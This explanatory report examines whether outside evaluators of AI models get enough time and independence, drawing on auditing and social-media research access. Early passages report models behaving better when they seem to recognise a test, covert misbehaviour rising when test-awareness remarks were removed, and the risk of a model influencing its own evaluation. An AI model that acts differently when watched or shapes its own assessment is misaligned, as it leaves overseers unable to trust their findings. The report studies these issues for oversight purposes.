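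Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. However, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test (Apollo calls this "verbalised evaluation awareness"). This made its good behaviour hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently with real users. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. Anthropic published a statement, which Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

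Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI's o3 shows why Apollo was cautious. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the model's reasoning during tests. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on the original 13.2% would have reported little more than half the rate found without the remarks.

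Apollo might not have settled the question with Opus 4.6 even with more days, because ordinary access does not let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning. Anthropic could suppress the model's internal representations of being in a test, and when it did, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

AISI did report findings on Opus 4.6 after its three days, but on the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage safety research. In these test scenarios, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but less likely to mention that it was being evaluated. It mentioned this in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. When AISI asked it to pick out the test from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

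A less careful team could have accurately reported that it found no egregious misalignment, which would have reassured many readers. Apollo chose not to, but it got no extra time, and Anthropic released the model without its assessment.

### Inspection time in other industries

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators often have only days and rarely more than a few weeks, while certification takes months in aviation, nuclear safety and even lower-risk consumer products. Their comparison doesn't measure how many more flaws assessors find in the extra months.

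A long process can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, managers who prioritized the company's timeline often overruled technical experts who raised concerns. AI developers racing towards a release may face similar pressure, and giving outside evaluators more time would not remove it.

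Financial auditing has a problem similar to evaluators' reliance on ready-made tests. Brundage and colleagues report that the US body that inspects auditors has repeatedly criticised box-checking that risks missing systemic problems. Tight deadlines might make this worse, since working through a checklist is quicker than an open-ended search.

### Replacing days with people, automation and information

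A developer could reasonably reply that days are a poor measure of effort. In the discovery model, six teams that search independently for three days are as likely to find a flaw as one team that searches for 18 days. Real teams fall short of this because they share rate limits and tend to try the same ideas. Some work also has to happen in order. A team must build a test before running it, and ten people will not necessarily build it ten times as fast as one.

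Extra people probably help most in tests of a model's safeguards, where different attackers try different approaches. Even then, an attacker with more resources may succeed where the testers failed. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their computer systems.

Automated testing can fit a lot of work into a short time. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran two open-ended investigations in which 20 AI agents tested the model at once, pooled their findings and chose 20 new directions to pursue. Each investigation repeated this about 50 times, for a total of roughly 1,000 agent runs. The agents clarified several weaknesses, including cases where the model complied with disguised versions of requests it normally refused. None of their findings broadly contradicted what Anthropic had already concluded. This could mean there was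 little left to find, or that the agents were better at exploring known problems than at discovering new kinds.

Automation also creates a risk, because a misaligned model that helps run its own evaluation could in principle influence the results. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this risk was significant with Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

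Richer information is the most promising substitute for more time, because it can reveal things that no amount of ordinary testing would. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, compared with a rate of 0.8% for saying so openly. Apollo Research argues on this basis that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the figures support its case, because an evaluator who could read only the model's words would have missed most of this awareness even with a month instead of a week. Evaluators would still need time to use the information, and more information can raise more questions, as happened when a review of incidents at OpenAI grew from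 two days to six.

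## How the power to withdraw access can soften findings

More time and better information make an evaluator more likely to discover a problem, but the public benefits only if the evaluator also reports it. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it, as *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains. If evaluators have an 80% chance of discovering a flaw and a 50% chance of reporting it if they do, the public has a 40% chance of hearing about it. A developer's power to withdraw access could lower the chance of a report, however long the evaluators had to look.

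### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose that an evaluator has a critical finding and can either report it candidly or tone it down. Let V be the value to the evaluator of future access to the developer's models, discounted because later access is worth less than access now. Let p be the chance that a candid report costs the evaluator this access, over and above the chance of losing it anyway. Let B be the credibility that the evaluator gains from candour. Candour pays when

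B > pV

In an invented example, access is worth 4 units a year indefinitely and the evaluator discounts future years at 10%, so the present value of access (V) is 40. If a candid report adds a 10% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 4. If the benefit of candour to the evaluator (B) is 3, the evaluator does slightly better by toning the report down. Candour would be the better choice only if the added risk were below 7.5%.

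| Evaluator's position | Access at risk (V) | Added chance of loss (p) | Expected cost (pV) | Gain from candour (B) | Does candour pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one developer | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Works with four developers, and only the criticised one might drop it | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Works with four developers, and each might drop it | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Has guaranteed access | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

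Having several clients helps because a candid report puts only part of the evaluator's access at risk. That protection disappears if the other developers also avoid evaluators known for harsh reports. Even a partial guarantee helps. Halving p to 0.05 would lower the expected loss to 2, and candour would be worthwhile even for an evaluator with only one client.

The incentive to soften findings depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that critical findings will lead to lost access, so it can exist even if the developer never makes a threat. Under one-off contracts, a developer can drop an evaluator by not hiring it again.

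The pressure to soften findings is probably greatest when the findings are ambiguous. When a result could be either a danger sign or a quirk of the test, few readers would ever learn that the evaluator had chosen the milder reading. Playing down clear evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons is riskier, because someone else is likely to find out after release and the evaluator would then lose a lot of credibility. Many evaluators are also honest enough to report a serious danger whatever the consequences for them.

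In DeAngelo's account of auditing, as Simunic and Stein describe it, auditors compete for new clients by bidding below cost for the first year. They expect to recover the loss through later fees, because audits cost them less as they learn the client's business. An auditor who loses the client early loses those future profits, which gives the client bargaining power.

DeAngelo argued that having many clients counteracts this power. An auditor caught going easy on one client could lose the others, and the risk to its future profits from them gives it a reason to behave well. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth 40 units, and softening a report for one of them brings a net gain of 1 unit. With a 1% chance that exposure would drive away the other four, the expected loss is 1.6 units, which exceeds the gain. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

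Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they gain experience with a client, and that DeAngelo said little about why clients would want a credible auditor. The second objection matters for AI because the bond works only if other developers would drop an evaluator for being too soft. A developer that wants the public to trust its safety claims might do so, but one that mainly wants an easy evaluation would not.

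### Why access matters to a nonprofit

METR would lose no fees if a developer cancelled an evaluation, but it uses developers' free model access for its research and engineering. Donors support METR, whose best-known work includes testing models before public release. If developers stopped inviting it, METR could still test released models, but it might find it harder to raise money, recruit researchers and influence decisions before a release.

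Evaluators also have few developers to choose from. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. An evaluator that studies the risks of those models could lose a large part of its subject if one developer withdrew access.

A nonprofit may also have an unselfish reason to avoid conflict with a developer. If its staff believe that their work makes AI safer, they may soften a blunt sentence to keep the access they need to catch something worse next year. They may occasionally be right to do so. But the developer has as much power over them as it would if they wanted money, and a good cause makes softening a finding easier to justify.

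### Where softening could enter an evaluation

Fear of losing access could affect what evaluators test, what they conclude and how they word their conclusions. Developers could also choose which evaluators to invite back.

An evaluator can avoid awkward findings by not looking for them. A team with ten days and twenty possible tests has to drop some, and it could drop those most likely to annoy the developer without writing anything false. It could also accept a narrower assignment than it wanted. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the scope of assessments that use non-public information. Published reports describe the tests evaluators ran but seldom mention the ones they considered and dropped.

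The same data can also support different conclusions. METR published the full range of time horizons it got for GPT-5.6 Sol by treating cheating in different ways. An evaluator anxious to please could have reported only the lowest figure and said it had followed its usual method.

Evaluators have even more room to soften findings through wording. "We found no sabotage" and "our tests could not rule out sabotage" might describe identical results, but the first is much more reassuring. Comparing drafts with final versions would reveal changes made after the developer's review, but not any softening the evaluator did mentally before writing the first draft.

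A developer's choice of evaluators can make published findings more favourable even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half are lenient, and developers invite back 70% of the strict ones and 90% of the lenient ones after each model. If no new evaluators join, only 22% of those still working after five rounds will be strict, and the published reports will be milder as a result.

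Researchers can tell this kind of selection apart from a change in evaluators' behaviour only by watching the same evaluators work under different incentives, as researchers did with pollution auditors in a field experiment in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

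The audit system still worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

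- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

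The researchers also arranged back-checks at some factories under the old system, without using them to monitor auditors or set their pay. This let them compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
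| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented readings just low enough to pass, and they failed to identify some very clean factories as well as dirty ones. This is much worse than softening a conclusion, because the regulator could learn little about any particular factory from the reports.

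The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories under the new system. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from auditors changing their behaviour, not from better auditors joining the scheme. Within these firms, the gap between audits and back-checks was also smaller under the new system, but this result was less certain (p = 0.12).

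Factories responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely high readings at factories under the old system made the effect look larger. With the highest 1% of readings capped, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations.

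The researchers changed several incentives at once, so they could not say how much each contributed. Auditors became independent of the factories, but they also received nearly double the usual fee and faced a real risk of exposure if they made up their data. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other because, for example, back-checks do little if factories still reward leniency, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. Some separate evidence supports performance pay. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as performance pay began, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

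The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that AI evaluators may report differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks them, but it cannot show how large the effect would be. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for small commercial contracts, and many had probably stopped doing the work, whereas evaluators such as METR take no fee and publish their methods. A central fund would therefore change less for METR than it did for these auditors, but a rule that kept developers from choosing their evaluators could still matter. Findings were also easier to check in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney about ten days later. Repeating an outside evaluation before a model's release usually requires the developer's help.

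### Opinion shopping

Financial auditing offers evidence about the developer's side of the relationship. A company is "opinion shopping" when it dismisses its auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion and get a better one elsewhere. Early US studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, found no general improvement, and concluded that opinion shopping did not work.

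Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it switches auditors is the wrong comparison. Suppose a company's finances are getting worse. Its auditor had a 40% chance of issuing an unfavourable opinion last year and would have a 70% chance this year, but a new auditor would have only a 40% chance. If the company switches, comparing the two years shows no gain, even though switching lowered this year's risk from 70% to 40%.

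Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that switched to predict the opinion each company would have received from its old auditor and from a new one. For US companies from 1996 to 1998, he estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, possibly because a late change gives the new auditor less time to find problems. If so, the effects of dependence and short access were combined.

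Lennox also looked at audit committees, the directors who are supposed to protect the integrity of audits. These committees were less likely to approve dismissals that his method classed as shopping. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, because managers pushed them out or because they no longer wanted to be involved.

The 17% figure depends on predictions of opinions that nobody issued, so it cannot prove what managers intended. Other research is mixed. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* reports that earlier studies of switching to avoid a modified opinion did not find successful shopping, and examines instead whether managers look for auditors who will allow lenient accounting estimates. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports newer research in which shopping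 helped companies in financial difficulty. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applies Lennox's method to Spanish companies. It found that companies could get better opinions by switching audit firms, but found no evidence that they could do so by switching partners within a firm.

AI developers could shop for evaluators more easily than listed companies can shop for auditors. A listed US company has to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission promptly when it changes auditors, and disclose any disagreements or modified opinions from the previous two years. An AI developer can invite a different evaluator next time without telling anyone. It can also go without outside evaluation, whereas a listed company must have its accounts audited.

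Clients can also punish an auditor for how it treated another client. US auditors issue an "adverse internal control opinion" when they find a serious weakness in a company's checks on its own financial reporting. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly, and looked specifically at clients that had not received one. According to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, an earlier draft covered 885 local offices over 13 years. An office that reported at least one such weakness saw its fees grow about 8% less the following year than they otherwise would have, on top of any fees it lost when criticised clients left.

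Cowle and Rowe found that audit offices that find more weaknesses tend to grow more slowly, which weakens the case that having many clients protects an auditor. If AI developers behaved the same way, a harsh report on one company's model could lead other companies to withdraw access, and an evaluator that works with four developers would risk losing its work with all of them. The study was not an experiment, so offices that find more weaknesses may differ from others in ways that also slow their growth.

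Criticising a client may hurt an individual's career even if their employer can afford to lose the client. In *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, Bakke and Rowe (2026) report that US audit partners who issued adverse opinions were more likely to be reassigned, and tended to end up with lower fees and less prestigious clients. The effects appeared stronger when the criticised client was economically important. Similarly, the head of an AI evaluator might want candour while a researcher who manages the relationship with one developer worries about ruining it.

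### Unconscious bias

An evaluator may soften findings without making the deliberate calculation that the incentive model describes. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that unconscious bias is far more common in auditing than deliberate corruption, which is probably the exception. In the psychological research they review, people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. They do this even when they are trying to be fair, and professionals do it too.

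*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a later experiment on whether people believe their own biased statements. Affiliation with an interested party influenced participants' private judgements as well as their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they said. If evaluators are similar, rewarding accuracy might not be enough to remove the bias.

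Moore and colleagues also describe how small concessions can build up. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong, so the auditor lets that pass too. Similarly, an evaluator who accepted a developer's explanation for strange behaviour in one AI model could find it awkward to reject the same explanation for the next.

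People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This could be a problem when an evaluator reviews a developer's safety case, or relies mainly on the developer's data, as METR did for Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluator then starts from the developer's interpretation and has to find reasons to disagree.

Moore and colleagues cite studies showing that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but they acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The later Gujarat experiment provides more direct evidence, though it also changed other incentives.

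If bias is mostly unconscious, evaluators can sincerely say they are independent and still be wrong, and their emails would not reveal the bias. But unconscious bias could also push evaluators towards alarming conclusions. Many chose this work because they believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and they may read doubtful evidence as support for that belief. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Fear of losing access would make an evaluator's reports milder, but the reports could still be too harsh overall.

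### Reputation, liability and rivals

An evaluator's reputation is probably the strongest protection against softened findings, because developers and governments have little use for an outside evaluation that nobody believes. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) offers some evidence from auditing that reputation can outweigh dependence on a client. Among financially distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive, although local audit offices had more to lose by upsetting them. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, which a large client's collapse would damage more.

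Reputation can deter evaluators from softening their findings only if people find out when they have done so. People learn of a bankruptcy within a year or two, but they may never learn that an evaluator skipped a test on an AI model, particularly if the underlying results are confidential. Reputation should therefore deter softening best when a hidden danger would later become obvious, and least when the finding is a matter of judgement.

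Auditors also face lawsuits and professional penalties. Moore and colleagues doubt that these are enough, because legal penalties are uncertain and distant while pressure from a client is immediate. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had an internal professional standards group, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. Enron's collapse in 2001 destroyed Andersen too, but the risk of such a penalty had not prevented the audit failure.

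AI evaluators have a weaker version of this protection. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude to anyone outside the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an accreditation programme and a body to oversee AI auditors. Without these, an evaluator that softened a report would risk its reputation but probably not a licence.

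Competition between evaluators can make soft findings less likely or more likely. If two independent teams test the same model and both publish, either can expose a soft report by the other. But if the developer will hire only one of them, each has a reason to seem easier to work with. The Trusted Professional's *More Competition Between Audit Firms Means More Opinion Shopping by Clients* describes a study that found this problem in auditing.

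### What is known about AI evaluators

People who work for evaluators take these risks seriously. Brundage and colleagues' paper, co-written by staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, among others, warns that public information rarely shows whether evaluators softened or withheld negative findings. It calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that would stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for waiting periods when people move between developers and evaluators. Co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove. These are reasons to believe the pressure exists, but none of them documents a case in which an evaluator softened a finding.

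No AI developer is publicly known to have ended an outside evaluator's access because of a critical finding. Social-media companies have cut off academic researchers, but that is a different relationship. The UK AI Security Institute was reportedly excluded from testing Claude Mythos 5.1, but that alone is not evidence of punishment, and the institute returned for Mythos 5.2.

Some critics have also been invited back. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR openly described the model's cheating and OpenAI's legal power over the report's conclusions. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called existing outside access insufficient for meaningful safety assessments. OpenAI nevertheless chose both organisations and two others for longer assessments inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).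 It signed the agreements on November 16, seven weeks after Apollo's post.

OpenAI evidently does not drop every evaluator that criticises it. But these are two of the best-known evaluators, and excluding them would have been embarrassing, especially after OpenAI had publicly promised to give outsiders access. A small evaluator with no public profile might expect different treatment. Apollo's criticism was also about access arrangements in general, which a developer may tolerate more easily than a finding that its new model is too dangerous to sell.

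After getting this access, Apollo still complained publicly in December, while its assessment was under way, that OpenAI had narrowed it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls this claim a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Any fear of losing access clearly did not silence Apollo completely.

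The lack of known retaliation is weak evidence that evaluators are free to be candid. Developers would have no reason to retaliate if they didn't mind criticism, but the same would be true if worried evaluators always softened their reports. Retaliation would become visible mainly when an evaluator criticized a developer after misjudging the risk or deciding to accept it, and confidentiality could hide even those cases.

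Published evaluations do not offer a fair test of whether depending on developers for access softens findings. METR has published both partnership and independent reports, but the independent ones all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, so a difference in tone between the two groups could come from the models, the developers or the depth of access.

No controlled study appears to have compared AI evaluators who depend on a developer for future access with evaluators who don't. A useful one would give several teams the same model and the same amount of time, and guarantee a random half of them access to the developer's next two models whatever they reported. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the guarantee could then compare the teams' choice of tests, conclusions and wording. Even a modest version would need many more teams than have ever tested one model before its release, and a developer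 willing to give up its choice of evaluators.

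## What happened when companies chose and cut off independent researchers

Social media companies have cut off outside researchers several times. Academics who study Facebook or X have depended on the company for data for longer than AI evaluators have depended on developers for models. Academics who lose access have more ways to keep working, though, because the platforms are already public. They can ask volunteers to share what they see, or scrape (automatically collect) public posts.

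From about 2010, many platforms voluntarily gave researchers data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls this period a "golden age" of access. Facebook sharply restricted its API in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of users. Twitter, now called X, kept a free academic programme until 2023.

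### The NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) studied political advertising on Facebook. The company's published library of political ads did not show how advertisers had targeted them, so about 16,000 volunteers installed the team's browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. The team combined this with the library's data on a public website, the Ad Observatory. Scientific American's *How Facebook Hinders Misinformation Research* reports that the project found ads promoting far-right militias and showed that Facebook had failed to identify about 10% of the political ads on its platform.

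In August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote that Facebook did so because the extension scraped data in breach of its terms, including data about people who had not agreed to it, and because the company was acting in line with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had sent a formal warning in October 2020. It had also offered the team its own data on ad targeting, which they declined.

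Parts of this explanation were weak. Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged that the order did not require it to close the accounts. Edelson said in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that the supposedly private data concerned advertisers, whose pages are public. Facebook also left the extension running, although the extension was the alleged threat to privacy. The researchers lost access to Facebook's own research tools, which they could reach only through their personal accounts.

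The researchers said Facebook cut them off hours after Edelson told it they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to The Independent. The timing looked like retaliation, but Facebook had objected to their scraping before the attack, and its deadline for them to stop had passed eight months before the cutoff. Edelson suggested a commercial motive, saying that her project was, to her knowledge, the only public source of data on how political ads were targeted.

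Whatever the motive, the closure stopped some research. The extension kept working, but the Ad Observatory shut down, along with a private tool that civil-society groups used to monitor misinformation. Other researchers who got data from the team lost access to it. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol attack.

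### CrowdTangle and Twitter's free data

Facebook singled out one team at NYU, but other cut-offs affected everyone who used a service. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began charging for data that academics had used for free. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that they had cancelled or halted more than 100 projects or moved them to other platforms.

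According to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), a team studying whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules lost its free access partway through, along with the data field it had used to identify ads. The new basic tier cost $200 for 15,000 tweets a month. The team still published its audit, so losing access can shrink a study without ending it.

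Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Researchers, journalists and watchdog groups had used the tool to track posts on Facebook and Instagram (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*). Meta said on CrowdTangle's help page that it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements on data-sharing. According to Nieman Lab, Meta had also complained that CrowdTangle's data could be incomplete or misleading, and had repeatedly disputed reporting that relied on it.

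Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, describes a survey that the same coalition ran three months before the closure. Of 36 respondents, 32 expected the closure to hinder their work. Only four of the 11 who had applied for the new library had received access. These forecasts come from a small group of worried users and are weak evidence of how much research actually stopped.

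Under the new arrangement, a data archive at the University of Michigan, rather than Meta, reviewed applications for the Content Library, so Meta could not easily turn away a particular critic. But Meta still decided what the library contained and who could apply, and it excluded commercial news organisations.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X argued that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping public data, and that the research had cost X millions of dollars in lost advertising. The institute filed briefs supporting CCDH.

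A federal judge dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, finding that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. X appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared sceptical of X's claims. The court had not ruled when the institute last updated its account.

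The court's finding of a punitive motive is the clearest in any of these disputes. But CCDH had already published, and the lawsuit did not make it change its conclusions. Any softening of research would have come from other researchers who saw a nonprofit spend years in court and chose safer subjects, and nobody has measured whether that happened.

### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta brought in academics, who worked with its staff on 17 planned papers about how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Meta and the academics also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project. He attended 350 online meetings, read drafts and internal documents, and interviewed people on both sides.

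The table shows how the two sides divided control. It is based on the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Wagner's account in Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), and a later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

| Part of the work | Academics | Meta |
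|---|---|---|
| Research questions and designs | Proposed and selected them | Could reject designs on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Changes to the platforms | Could test simple changes, such as a chronological feed | Refused to let them invent new features to test |
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the studies |
| Data | Could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen | Collected the data with NORC, a research organisation, and kept the raw data on individual users |
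| Conclusions and wording | Lead authors had the final say | Could not censor findings |
| Order of the papers | Agreed it with Meta | Recommended which to finish first |

#### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three reported experiments that altered consenting users' feeds for three months around the election. One, by Guess and colleagues, replaced Facebook's usual personalised, algorithmic ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to the University of Texas at Austin, users with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more political content, more untrustworthy content, and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences.

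Another experiment, with a sample of 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts. A third, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, concluded that like-minded sources are "prevalent but not polarizing". The changes greatly affected what people saw, but the researchers found little sign that they altered political attitudes. Removing reshared posts did reduce people's political knowledge.

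Later results were similar. In the advertising study, removing political ads had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

These findings suited Meta, but that is not evidence of bias, because an entirely independent team with the same design could easily have found the same thing. Three months is a short time to change someone's politics, and Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the hardest time to detect a fall in polarisation.

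#### Independence by permission

Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He still concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had agreed not to interfere with the findings, but it had decided whether the research could happen and what the academics could find out about its systems.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits that description, a team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom on Facebook, and Meta declined to provide it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics regretted the lack of network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they would have been able to use some. Another team on the project was already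 using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld this information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

The order of publication also favoured Meta. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to have the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. This made practical sense, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in leading journals. But the first headlines were about how little Facebook seemed to matter, while at least 13 papers were still unfinished.

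Meta then claimed more than the papers did. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said they added to a growing body of research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to issue Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when the lead academics objected. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that the outside researchers had had "full operational and intellectual independence".

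#### The feed changed during the experiment

A more serious problem with the chronological-feed experiment emerged in 2024. The experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's normal one from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The published paper on the experiment did not report that the normal feed had changed partway through.

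Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021. They argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

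A rough calculation suggests how large that part might be. Suppose untrustworthy posts made up 100 units of the chronological feed and 59 units of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, so the ordinary algorithm would have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 41% less. The 24% drop overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which would put the figure nearer 32%. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect, so both figures are rough. The algorithm probably still reduced exposure to such content, but by less than the paper implied.

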